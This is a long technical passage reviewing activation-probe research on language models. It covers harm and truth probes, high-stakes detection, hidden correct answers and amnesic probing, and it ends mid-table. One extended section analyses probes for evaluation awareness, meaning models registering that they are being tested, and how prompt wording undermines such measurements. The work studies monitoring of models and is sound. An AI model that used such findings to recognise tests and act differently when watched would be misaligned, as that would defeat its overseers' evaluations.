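Each word now appears equally often with each verdict, so a classifier that adds up scores for single words can do no better than chance. If a linear probe succeeds on dishes and drinks that were not in its training data, the model must have combined the item with its temperature by the layer being probed.

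Wang and colleagues paired harmful requests with harmless versions by replacing the dangerous part, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Their probes, trained on the usual data sets, classified only 8% to 37% of the harmless versions correctly. When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless versions of two data sets, accuracy on these rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes evidently relied heavily on how the requests were phrased. When asked directly, the models classified at least 96.5% of requests correctly, so the probes did not fail because the models lacked knowledge about harm.

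The probes could separate the classes in the training data by phrasing, without using that knowledge. A probe trained on minimal pairs might do much better. Wang and colleagues also report only how many texts the probes flagged. It would be more informative to know how often a harmful request scored above its own harmless version. If this happened in 95% of pairs, the probes would have learned something about harm as well as a great deal about phrasing.

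The forum post that describes the monitoring probe also reports a more encouraging result. Its author tested a refusal direction on harmful and harmless prompts that share the same alarming words, and it reached an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.59 for a baseline based on text statistics. The author chose the best of five layers on the same data, but the top layers scored almost equally, so that choice can't explain much of the gap.

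Another test reverses the minimal pair by keeping a text's meaning and changing its surface form. A probe that fails this test may have learned surface features, or the model's own representation may depend on them. To distinguish these possibilities, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, trained new probes on altered texts. They altered true and false statements by adding typos, changing the word order or translating them into French and Spanish. On the original statements in their simplest data set, the probes on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of at least 0.96. The scores fell as the statements became less predictable to the model, even though the probes had been trained on each alteration.

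Haller and colleagues conclude that how models represent truth depends on how closely a statement resembles their training data. Part of the decline may have a simpler cause. If typos garble the name of a city, the model may be unable to identify the city, and it would then judge the statement's truth less accurately even if its representation of truth were otherwise robust.

### From written examples to natural text

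Researchers often have a language model write their training texts, because this makes it easy to control format and topic. These texts have their own recurring patterns, as the failed probe for lasting emotions showed. A probe that also works on natural text is less likely to depend on those patterns.

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to recognise conversations that could lead to significant harm. When they asked GPT-4o directly for examples, it relied too much on particular words, so they had it invent situations first and then write messages in different languages, lengths, tones and styles. They also used a word-count classifier to find and discard texts dominated by giveaway words such as "trivial". Probes trained on one tone, length, language or style worked about equally well on the others.

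The researchers then tested the probes on six other data sets, five of them natural. The best design, which combined all the tokens with learned weights, averaged an AUROC above 0.95 on the development sets. On the test sets, it did about as well as medium-sized language models prompted or fine-tuned for the task. The probe that read only the last token did consistently poorly. GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test texts, so some of the transfer may reflect how GPT-4o labels high stakes, although manual checks mostly agreed with its labels.

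### Thirty-six wordings of the same contrast

The tests so far mostly change the texts that a probe classifies, but the wording of the prompts that define the probe's direction can matter just as much.

*Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a widely used probe for evaluation awareness. Its direction is the difference between the mean activations on prompts that suggest a test and on prompts that suggest ordinary use. Researchers then measure how well this direction separates 400 other prompts, half from tests and half from ordinary use. Two studies used such scores to compare models and reached different conclusions. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) found that scores rose with size across 15 models. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness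 Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) found no such pattern in 11 models. In the Gemma 2 family, the AUROC fell from 0.756 for the smallest model to 0.586 for the largest.

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, wrote six texts that announce a test and six that describe ordinary use. Combining them gives 36 pairs, and Noël put each pair around identical task text, so the 36 directions for a model could differ only because of the wording. The score is the largest value of |AUROC − 0.5| across layers, which treats a direction and its opposite as equally good. These are the scores of four Qwen2.5 models for three of the pairs. All three use the same description of a test, a trial that overseers watch live:

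| Description of ordinary use | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent midway through a user's task | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A model that serves requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private chat with an ordinary person | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

Across all 36 pairs, the correlations ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, with 21 positive and 15 negative. The trends in both published studies fall within this range. A researcher who uses only one wording therefore unknowingly determines whether larger models seem more or less aware of tests.

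With only four models, correlations this strong can easily arise by chance. In fact, if every trend were random and equally likely to go up or down, all six descriptions of a test would produce trends in both directions with a probability of about 0.83:

(1 − 2 · (½)⁶)⁶ ≈ 0.83

To check whether the trends were noise in the test items, Noël split the items in half and computed each wording's slope on each half. The two sets of slopes correlated at 0.78, or 0.87 after a correction for the halved test length. So each wording produces a fairly stable trend in these four models, but it might produce a different one in four other models of the same sizes.

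The directions also differed. Two directions from the same wording, built on separate halves of the task texts, had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs of wordings averaged 0.37. Noël's main analysis averages hidden states over the prompt's tokens, so the words of the framing could dominate because there are so many of them, but the results for the last token alone were similar (0.98 and 0.35).

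The 0.9995 figure is so high partly because the task text is identical on both sides of each contrast and cancels out. The 0.37 figure includes pairs of directions that share one of their two texts. Noël attributes 27% of the directions' variance to a part that all wordings share, 40% to the description of the test and 32% to the description of ordinary use. Two directions that share neither text should therefore have a cosine of about 0.27. That is low for directions that supposedly measure the same thing, but unrelated directions in a space of a thousand or more dimensions would have a cosine near zero. The shared part could represent being tested, or something else the six descriptions have in common, such as a formal tone.

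A smaller experiment in the blog post *Hidden Evaluation Awareness* suggests that other parts of the prompt also matter. Its author added or left out an instruction to guess whether a text comes from testing or deployment. Including the instruction while building the direction lowered the AUROC for Gemma 3 1B. For Gemma 3 4B, it raised the AUROC substantially and moved the best layer from the first to one near the end. Nguyen and colleagues had used this instruction only to build their direction, while Chaudhary and colleagues had also used it during the test.

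### How many wordings a comparison needs

Noël divided the variance in the scores among its sources. In the Qwen2.5 family, consistent differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of it. The interaction between wording and model accounted for much more, meaning that different wordings ranked the models differently.

The consequences for a comparison depend on how many wordings and test items the researcher uses. Generalizability theory, which psychologists developed for measurements of people, provides a formula for this:

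reliability = V(m) / (V(m) + V(mw)/k + V(mi)/n + V(res)/(kn))

V(m) is the variance between models, V(mw) is the interaction between model and wording, V(mi) is the interaction between model and test items, and V(res) is the remaining variance. The researcher averages over k wordings and n blocks of items. A reliability of 1 means new wordings and items would give the same differences between models, and 0.80 is a conventional minimum. The formula omits variance from wordings that raise every model's score by the same amount, because it doesn't affect the comparison.

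Suppose the variances are 1 for models, 9 for wording by model, 0.5 for items by model and 2 for the remainder:

| Wordings | Item blocks | Denominator | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 + 9 + 0.5 + 2 = 12.5 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 100 | 1 + 9 + 0.005 + 0.02 = 10.025 | 0.10 |
| 36 | 4 | 1 + 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.014 = 1.389 | 0.72 |

Using a hundred times as many test items hardly helps, because the extra items don't change the 9. Adding wordings reduces it directly. The last row assumes 36 independent wordings, but combining six texts with six others gives fewer independent wordings than that. When Noël allowed for this in the real data, the reliability of the full design fell from 0.63 to 0.26.

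With one wording and one sample of items, the reliability in the Qwen2.5 models was 0.018. Unlimited items would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541. If the models differed as much as the published scores suggest, about nine wordings would raise the reliability to 0.80.

Details that papers rarely report had an even larger effect. Noël tried 12 versions of the procedure that all fit the published description but differed in, for example, the layers searched and whether blank tokens counted. The choice of version accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other source. At one point, a change in how a file encoded line breaks reversed the sign of a main result.

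Other studies have matched their prompts more closely. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds a direction from 16 pairs with the same style, length and topic, and tests it on separate data sets. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) matches length and format for six of its ten probes and keeps each prompt on one side of the split. Matching removes several possible artefacts, but a prompt that suggests a test must still use particular words to do so. Noël's directions differed even though the task text around the wording was identical.

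### Directions stripped of content

A more basic problem is that the 400 test prompts these studies share differ in format. The prompts labelled as tests are artificial multiple-choice questions, and the others are real user requests. A classifier that counted words separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.993. Its most useful words included "choices" for the tests and "write" for the requests. Any direction related to format will therefore score well on these prompts. The result doesn't show that the probes are worse than the classifier, because the classifier learned from labelled examples of the test set and the probes did not.

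To find out how well, Noël used a control task for directions. Manek's direction is an average of differences between two versions of about 200 questions. Noël reversed the sign of each difference at random:

d = average of s(i) · (a(i) − b(i)), where each s(i) is +1 or −1

Here a(i) and b(i) are the hidden states for the two versions of question i. The random signs remove any consistent link to evaluation but leave the rest of the procedure unchanged. Across four models and two prompt formats, these content-free directions scored 70% to 116% as high as the published directions. For Qwen2.5-7B, the published score was 0.190, and the content-free directions averaged 0.220 in one format and 0.203 in the other.

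It may seem odd that a direction without content can score above zero at all. If the two groups of prompts have very different average hidden states, almost any direction will pick up some of the difference. Noël estimates that a random direction separates the groups by about

d ≈ |δ| / √(total variance within the groups)

standard deviations, where δ is the difference between the two averages. By the formula given earlier, a separation of 0.25 standard deviations gives an AUROC of 0.57, which is about what Noël's estimate predicts for a single layer. The measured average was 0.60. The published score then takes the best of all the layers and counts deviations in either direction, which raises it further. A researcher should therefore compare a probe's score with what content-free directions achieve under the same procedure, and not with 0.5.

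### Which published results survived

Chaudhary and colleagues' trend held up under the one correction that Noël could apply. Choosing the best layer inflates every model's score, but by about the same amount for small and large models, so subtracting this inflation lowered the correlation with size only from 0.60 to 0.56. This is a fairly weak test, because Noël could not run the comparison with content-free directions on Chaudhary and colleagues' 15 models.

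The evidence does not support Manek's main claim that the best layer moves from late to early as models in the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families get larger. The layer curves are almost flat near their peaks, and resampling the test items moved the peak across 26% of the layers in the median model and up to 83% in one. The best depth may still change with size, but the position of the peak is too unstable to show it.

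The peak for Qwen2.5-14B was at the first of 48 layers. Manek reads the input to each layer, so the hidden states there were apparently the bare embeddings. Manek averages the scores over all the tokens of a prompt, which makes a score computed from embeddings a weighted word count. Such a score can't reflect an abstract understanding of the context. The peak therefore points to a different explanation from Manek's suggestion that larger models may represent the evaluation context more abstractly, which would make it available from earlier layers.

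Noël's main analysis is limited to four models from one family, none larger than 7 billion parameters. Noël later added six Qwen3 models and four OLMo-2 models of up to 32 billion parameters. The trends again went in both directions, but the share of variance due to the models was higher, at 3.2% and 13.1%, and 83% of the OLMo-2 trends were positive. The exact figures from the main analysis therefore don't carry over to other families. They also describe the measurement and don't show whether models represent being tested.

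The reanalysis was possible only because both groups had released their data. Noël also found that two of the released score files seem to have their layers and test items swapped, and that the sign of the published trend depends on which arrangement is correct. Noël wrote to both groups about this, and neither appears to have published a reply by early December 2026.

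## Whether hidden states reveal a correct answer the model does not give

The correct answer to a factual question is usually not in the prompt. If a probe could find it in the hidden states of a model that answers wrongly, those states would contain information that is in neither the prompt nor the reply. By contrast, a probe that finds a review's verdict on a meal recovers something any reader of the prompt could learn.

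Most studies give the probe an easier task, which is to predict whether the model's answer is correct. A probe can do this well for at least four reasons, and each calls for a different comparison:

| What the probe may detect | What to compare it with |
|---|---|
| The answer itself | A classifier that sees the text of the answer |
| The model's confidence | The model's output probabilities |
| The difficulty of the question | Features of the question, or another model's hidden states |
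| Knowledge that the output conceals | All of the above, which the probe has to beat |

A probe can predict a model's errors without any information about the right answer. It can do so by detecting that a question is hard, just as someone who knows nothing about buses can guess that a small model will get a question about an obscure bus wrong.

### Forecasting the reply from the prompt

The hidden state at the end of a chat prompt can encode the tone of the coming reply and may encode other attributes too. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained small neural networks, called probes, on prompt states to predict six attributes: the reply's length, its number of reasoning steps, the animal a model would introduce into a story, the option it would choose after an explanation, whether its chosen option would be correct, and whether its stance on a statement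 would match the facts. They discarded replies that revealed the animal or the option at the start, so the probes could not succeed by predicting the first token.

In the chat models, the lengths and step counts that the probes predicted correlated strongly with the real ones. On the other four tasks, the probes beat random guessing, even on data sets they had not trained on. The models themselves were much worse than the probes at estimating how long their replies would be. Dong and colleagues conclude that models plan parts of a reply as soon as they have read the prompt.

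Random guessing is a weak baseline, though, because a classifier that saw only the question could learn that "Why are oceans important to the global ecosystem?" calls for a longer answer than a request for a date. The data also include states from partly written replies, because the researchers cut replies off at random points before the key information to enlarge the data set. In one example, the model explains that a person who wants company would go to a populated area, then chooses the option "populated areas". A probe that reads a state late in this explanation could predict the choice largely from what the model has already written, rather than from a plan. But in a separate experiment on two of the tasks, accuracy was high at the start of the reply, fell in the middle and recovered towards the end, so partly written replies can't explain the whole result.

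Length was most predictable from the middle layers, and the choice of animal or option from later ones. Correctness was about equally predictable from all but the first few layers. Because this signal appears so early, it seems more likely to reflect the difficulty of the question than an assessment of an answer the model has not yet computed.

Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to predict whether models with 7 to 70 billion parameters would answer trivia questions correctly, using hidden states from after the question and before the first token of the reply. The probes also predicted correctness on other sets of factual questions, and did so better than the models' stated confidence. This transfer makes it unlikely that the probes relied on quirks of the trivia questions. They could still have been detecting difficulty, since obscure facts are hard in every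 data set.

### Difficult for any model, or for this one

A probe at the last prompt token gives one score per question, so at most it can predict how likely the model is to answer that question correctly. This likelihood measures difficulty in a broad sense. It is not yet known whether the probe detects what makes a question hard for models in general or something specific to this model.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict one model's correctness from another model's hidden states. They used Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on three sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems. The probes read the hidden states at the last token of the question. On the full test sets, another model's states predicted correctness about as well as the model's own for two of the three models on factual questions, and for all three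 in mathematics.

Despite these results, a model's states could still contain information specific to that model. The models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions, so if Gemma's states indicate whether Gemma knows the answer, a probe on them will usually predict Llama's success too. Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested the same probes only on questions that exactly one of the two models had answered correctly. On factual questions, a model's own states now predicted its success better than the other model's states did in all nine combinations of model and data set, by about 5%. In mathematics they still had no advantage.

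This gap includes a penalty for using Gemma's states as well as the benefit of using Llama's own. On the questions where the two models disagree, Llama is wrong whenever Gemma is right, so any sign in Gemma's states that its answer is correct misleads a probe for Llama's correctness. The gap is still evidence of model-specific information, because Gemma's states could not mislead the probe in this way if they reflected only the question. The predictions were also much less accurate on these questions than on the full sets.

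The factual advantage appeared in the early to middle layers and grew with depth. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that it comes from retrieving facts from memory, which would fit the causal tracing experiments described earlier. But a sign of successful retrieval is closer to confidence than to concealed knowledge, and the model can successfully retrieve the wrong fact. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) argue that hidden states mainly reflect this kind of recall, not truth. When a false answer draws on something the model associates with the subject, its hidden states largely overlap with those of true answers, and standard detectors fail. False answers without such an association form a separate cluster that detectors find easily.

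How much the hidden states add also varies between models. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* compares probes for correctness with classifiers that use the question's wording, year, subject area and expected difficulty. On Qwen3-1.7B, the probe beat the best of these classifiers by 2.4 percentage points on all questions and trailed it by 2.5 points on obscure ones, both within the variation between test folds. On Llama 3.2 3B, the probe led by 21 to 25 points on two standard sets of trivia questions. The lead changed by less than 2 points between Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, so size does not explain the difference, but training may. Meta trained the Llama 3 models to refuse questions that they would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly, and the published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe no such step. Such training would favor internal representations of the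 limits of the model's knowledge.

### Two answers to the same question

Comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question holds the question's difficulty constant. But this requires reading hidden states after the reply has begun, so the probe may just be detecting an answer the model has already written.

In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) studied Ouro-RLTT, a model that runs its 48 layers four times for each token, on logic puzzles whose answer is true, false or unknown. He first probed hidden states up to the line where the model gives its final answer. An audit then showed that the correct conclusion appeared before that line in 56% of the answers, so the probe may have been checking a conclusion instead of predicting one.

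In a new test, Kirin used only the first 48 tokens of replies that had not yet stated an answer. The probe predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities of the tokens written so far. But on 1,164 further questions, those probabilities combined with simple features of the question predicted correctness about as well as the probe.

The probe scored the correct reply above an incorrect reply to the same question in 74% of 73 pairs. The standard error is about 5 percentage points, so this is clearly better than chance, and differences in difficulty between questions can't explain it. However, a language model that Kirin fine-tuned to read the same 48 tokens as text did about as well, so much of what the probe detected was visible in the reply's text.

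In *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) use a classifier that reads hidden states at the exact answer tokens, the part of a reply that spells out the answer, such as the company's name in a longer sentence about buses. It detected errors better there than earlier methods did. Since the answer has already been written at that point, a probe there can draw on everything the model has computed about how the answer fits the question. The paper also reports that a model may encode the correct answer while writing a wrong one.

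The classifiers generalized to new data only when the task required similar skills, which is evidence against a single truth signal for all questions. This could happen because the model checks different kinds of answers in different ways, or because the classifier learns what correct answers to one kind of question tend to look like.

### Ranking every candidate answer

To claim that a model knows more than it says, researchers need a definition of knowledge that applies to its hidden states and its output alike. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, base theirs on ranking. For each question, they collect correct and incorrect candidate answers and score each one with some function S. The model's knowledge of the answer, relative to S, is the share of pairs that S puts in the right order:

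K = (pairs with S(correct answer) > S(incorrect answer)) / (all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer)

K is an AUROC computed within one question. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some function of its internal states has a higher average K than every function of its output probabilities, by a statistically significant margin.

One of their questions asks which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. These are the scores from Gemma 2 9B:

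| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of calling it true | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The fourth column shows the probability the model gave to "True" when the researchers asked it whether each candidate was correct. The probe ranks both correct answers above the other four, but it gives all six a probability below 0.5, so a threshold of 0.5 would have rejected them all.

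The full study covers about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct one if it was missing. They trained a linear probe on the hidden states of question-answer pairs. The training and test questions shared no people, companies or works. The probe's K was higher than that of every output-based score for all three models and all four kinds of question. The average relative gap was 40% (57% for Gemma, 48% for Mistral and 14% for Llama). In a smaller experiment with Qwen3-32B, the gap was 12.5%.

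The definition compares the probe with every possible function of the output probabilities, but the study tried only three, none of them trained. Gekhman and colleagues call their result a lower bound because a better internal score might reveal more knowledge. But a better output-based score would shrink the gap between the two, so the true gap could be smaller or larger than the study measured.

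For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts. This is the most striking result, but its strength depends on the number of wrong candidates. A random ranking would put a single correct answer first 20% of the time with four wrong answers, as in the Volvo example, and about 1% of the time with 100.

Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 sampled answers also improved accuracy, but only a little. The models' default answers were right 21.2% of the time, the most probable of the sampled answers 22.3%, and the answers chosen with the probe 23.7%. A perfect selector would have reached 44.3%. The gain was smallest for Gemma (from 22.7% to 23.7%), which had the largest gap in K, and larger for Llama (from 22.1% to 25.4%), which had the smallest. A large gap in K therefore doesn't mean that choosing answers with the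 probe will improve accuracy much.

*Revealing economic facts* (2025) deals with numbers rather than the names studied in *Inside-Out*. A linear model trained on the hidden states with a few dozen labelled examples often estimated economic statistics more accurately than the language model's written answers, especially for less common statistics. Part of this advantage could come from inference. If the hidden state for a region reflects that it is rural and poor, the linear model can learn from the labelled examples how those traits relate to unemployment and predict the region's rate, even if the language model never stored the figure.

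### When the output already contains the verdict

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (September 2026), Villuri, Shaik and Doboli measured how much a hidden-state probe adds to what the model's output shows. They asked models to write the conclusion of a logical argument, then tried to predict whether it was correct. Their baseline used ten features of the visible answer, such as its length, format and completeness. For Qwen3-4B, the baseline reached an AUROC of 0.947 and the probe 0.818. Under more lenient grading, the figures were 0.970 and 0.837. Combining the two predicted correctness no better than the baseline alone.

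The reason was that these models tended to fail by writing fragments or half-conclusions, which made the errors easy to see. The ten features probably also had an advantage in training, because only 5.5% of the conclusions counted as correct under strict grading, and a classifier with ten weights needs fewer examples than one with thousands. The hidden states may well contain the same features, but the experiment provides no evidence that they contain more.

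The labels also affected the results. When the researchers graded answers by counting keywords, the probe scored 0.856 even on new material, compared with 0.870 for the surface features. Keyword-based labels depend partly on an answer's wording, so anything that reflects the wording can predict them.

Villuri and colleagues changed the task so that the visible answer could no longer provide clues. The model had to reply YES or NO to whether a given conclusion followed from the premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and each of the others differed from a valid one by a single change in meaning. Qwen3-0.6B replied YES every time, but a probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964 on argument structures absent from the probe's training data.

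Most of this apparently hidden knowledge was present in the model's output. For each trial, the researchers computed the margin, which is the model's output score for YES minus its score for NO. The margin alone, with no probe and no training, had an AUROC of 0.887. Its average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, so even the lowest margins favoured YES. Subtracting a single constant, fitted on other argument structures, from every margin raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Showing the model four worked examples had about the same effect.

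| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when limited to YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

In the larger models, the probe's lead is about 0.01. The probe gave the right verdict on 52 (63.4%) of the 82 trials that Qwen3-4B got wrong in free-form replies. But its overall accuracy was only 95.0%, compared with the model's 93.2%, so it must also have been wrong on about 30 trials that the model got right. A probe's success on a model's errors therefore overstates its advantage unless the errors it would introduce are subtracted.

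A misplaced threshold can't explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found, because their measure K, like AUROC, depends only on the order of the scores. The gap may instead come from the probe's training, or the models may hold knowledge that their output doesn't reflect.

*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) measures how much hidden states improve a classifier already trained on output information. Adding them raised AUROC by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model on multiple-choice questions, but by only 0.002 and 0.004 on a task that depends on whether an identifier exists in a fixed knowledge base. Hidden states alone scored higher on the identifier task than on the multiple-choice questions, but so did output information alone, which left almost no room for improvement. A probe's high score is therefore little indication of how much it adds to output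 information.

### An ant on a grid

Even with one-word answers, a probe may rely on whether a conclusion sounds plausible. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises from the logic task, a probe on the conclusion alone still reached an AUROC of 0.817. So they built a second task in which all candidates are equally plausible. An ant starts at the origin of a grid and makes several moves, such as three units left and two units up. The candidate states where it ends up. Every false position is the true end point of another path with the same number of moves, so the position alone doesn't show whether the candidate is correct. A probe given only the candidate scored exactly 0.500.

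| AUROC, Qwen3-0.6B | Margin | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Paths of 2 or 3 moves | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Paths of 4 to 6 moves | 0.54 | 0.58 |

The model again replied YES to everything. On short paths, the hidden states distinguished true from false positions better than the output did, by about 0.12, a larger gap than in the logic task. On long paths, neither distinguished them well. Villuri and colleagues take this as a sign that their method doesn't falsely detect hidden knowledge when a model can't solve the task.

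On short paths, the probe could still make a good guess by comparing the numbers in the candidate position with those in the moves, without following the path. For example, three units left and two units up lead to (−3, 2), which repeats the numbers in the moves, while a false position taken from another path will often contain other numbers. This cue is less reliable on longer paths, where moves along the same axis add up or cancel. Testing the candidate alone can't detect the cue, because it depends on the match between the candidate and the path. If the probe used it, the hidden states would still contain evidence that the output doesn't reflect, but this would be evidence of matching numbers rather than a computed end point. Paths with two moves along the same axis would help to distinguish these explanations.

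### "An answer is present" and "the answer is correct"

The choice of baseline seems to have reversed the conclusion of *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, October 2026). The paper computes a direction from the hidden states of correct and incorrect answers to 50 questions, then uses it to choose among the options of multiple-choice questions. Its current subtitle is "Mostly Not", but another version, titled *Correctness Is a Direction*, argues that models hold information about correctness internally and lose it on the way to the output.

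*Correctness Is a Direction* distinguishes two directions that are easy to confuse. In the notation used here:

d_present = mean of [h(question, correct answer) − h(question)]

d_correct = mean of [h(question, correct answer) − h(question, wrong answer)]

The formula for d_present compares a question that has an answer with one that has none, so it mostly captures what any answer, right or wrong, adds to the hidden state. In the formula for d_correct, both sides contain an answer, so whatever answers have in common cancels out.

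A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that any answer shifts the hidden state by a vector a, that a correct one shifts it further by a perpendicular vector c, and that the noise is equally large in every direction. Then d_present = a + c and d_correct = c. Projecting onto d_present instead of d_correct multiplies the separation between right and wrong answers by:

|c| / √(|a|² + |c|²)

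If a is five times as long as c, this factor is about 0.2. Two groups two standard deviations apart along d_correct (AUROC 0.92) would then be only 0.39 standard deviations apart along d_present (AUROC 0.61).

The measurements follow this pattern. They come from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, mostly with four options, at 70% of depth:

| | Signal-to-noise ratio of d_present | Accuracy with d_present | Signal-to-noise ratio of d_correct | Accuracy with d_correct |
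|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 49.7 | 39.0% | 8.4 | 60.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 27.2 | 28.4% | 10.1 | 67.6% |

The ratio measures how consistent a direction is across the examples used to compute it. By this measure, d_present is far better, but it predicts correctness poorly and barely beats guessing in Gemma. A very consistent direction can therefore represent something other than correctness.

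*Correctness Is a Direction* made the stronger claim that d_correct beats the model's own output. For Qwen-2.5-7B on ARC-Challenge, using d_correct raised accuracy from 48% to 80%. The 48% comes from cloze scoring, which rates each option by the average log-probability of its tokens as a continuation of the question. This is a poor measure of what a model would answer, because the options never appear together in the prompt and different phrasings of an answer, such as "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", split the probability.

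The current abstract covers 12 models instead of five and adds a stronger baseline, in which the model sees lettered options and the researchers read the probabilities of the letters. The direction still beats cloze scoring in 34 of 36 combinations of model and knowledge benchmark, but it loses to the best lettered baseline in all 36, by 3.4 to 26.0 percentage points. The abstract doesn't mention the earlier conclusion or explain the change. These figures suggest that the conclusion changed because the model, when shown lettered options, could already express what the direction recovered and cloze scoring missed. Armstrong and colleagues now describe the direction as a readout of the model's answer decision, so on these benchmarks it gives no evidence of knowledge missing from the output.

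An earlier experiment in *Correctness Is a Direction* suggested the same conclusion. Models generated five answers to each of a set of trivia questions, and the experiment used the direction to choose one. Accuracy was 35.3%, compared with 36.0% for the model's default answer. Choosing a correct answer whenever there was one would have given 46.7%. The paper attributes the lack of improvement to a mismatch in format, since the direction came from short answers and the generated ones were often full sentences.

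The exception is TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. There the direction was more accurate than the output in 11 of 12 models, by up to 41.3 points. A direction computed from the answers without their questions achieved 96% of this accuracy. The probe may therefore detect wording, because true answers to such questions often deny or qualify something. But the direction also separated true from false statements in other data without further training, which makes wording alone a less likely explanation.

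Armstrong and colleagues attribute most of the advantage to a truth component in the answer text. A model that learned to continue human writing can be expected to give a common misconception a high probability, even if its hidden states represent the statement as false. In Qwen2.5-14B the advantage disappears, apparently because the output of larger models comes to match the distinctions in their hidden states.

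## Testing whether the model uses what a probe finds

If a probe recovers the verdict on the meal from the hidden state at "was", and the result holds under all the controls described so far, then the verdict is decodable at that layer and position. But the model uses it there only if changing only the verdict in that hidden state would change the output. A probe can't test this because it doesn't change the computation.

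Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that a network can hold information its task doesn't require. They trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every sentence's main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They then trained probes to tell past from present tense. For one type of network, the probes were 82.8% accurate when the network had been trained only on past-tense sentences and 82.9% accurate when it had been trained on the same amount of mixed-tense data.

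Much of this information came from the ready-made word vectors that the networks started with. With random word vectors, the two figures fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still above the 50% expected from guessing. In another experiment, the task depended only on the first letters of two strings, and the researchers inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. Probes detected the "c" well above chance, but less accurately in networks with shorter vectors.

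These were not language models. Predicting all kinds of text requires so many properties that it is hard to name one a language model never needs. For a single prompt, however, the hidden states probably hold a lot of information that is irrelevant to the reply.

### Removing the property

If the model uses a property, removing it should change the predictions. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this on BERT:

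1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the hidden states.
2. Project the hidden states so that this classifier has nothing left to work with.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected states and project again, until no classifier does noticeably better than always guessing the most common class.
4. Run the rest of the model on the projected states and measure how much its predictions change.
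5. Repeat the test with the same number of random directions, since almost any change to the hidden states can do damage.

For a classifier with weights w, the projection is:

h′ = h − (w · h / |w|²) w

In the earlier example with two coordinates, (s + n, n), s is 1 for a favourable review and 0 for an unfavourable one, n is noise, and the best probe has weights w = (1, −1). If n is 0.4 for both kinds of review, then for the favourable one w · h is 1.4 − 0.4 = 1 and |w|² is 2, so the projection subtracts half of (1, −1). For the unfavourable one, w · h is 0, so the projection changes nothing.

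| | Original | After the first projection | After the second | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | (1.4, 0.4) | (0.9, 0.9) | (0, 0) | (0.9, 0.4) |
| Unfavourable | (0.4, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.4) | (0, 0) | (0.9, 0.4) |

After the first projection, the original probe no longer works, but both coordinates are still 0.5 higher for favourable reviews. A new classifier with weights (1, 1) can use this difference. Projecting out its direction removes both the verdict and the noise, n. If the model used n for something else, its predictions would get worse, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that it had used the verdict.

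Elazar and colleagues removed six grammatical properties from BERT's last layer and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. The words were visible in the input, so the model's accuracy before the removal was 94%.

| Property removed | Directions removed | Accuracy | Accuracy with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to other words | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
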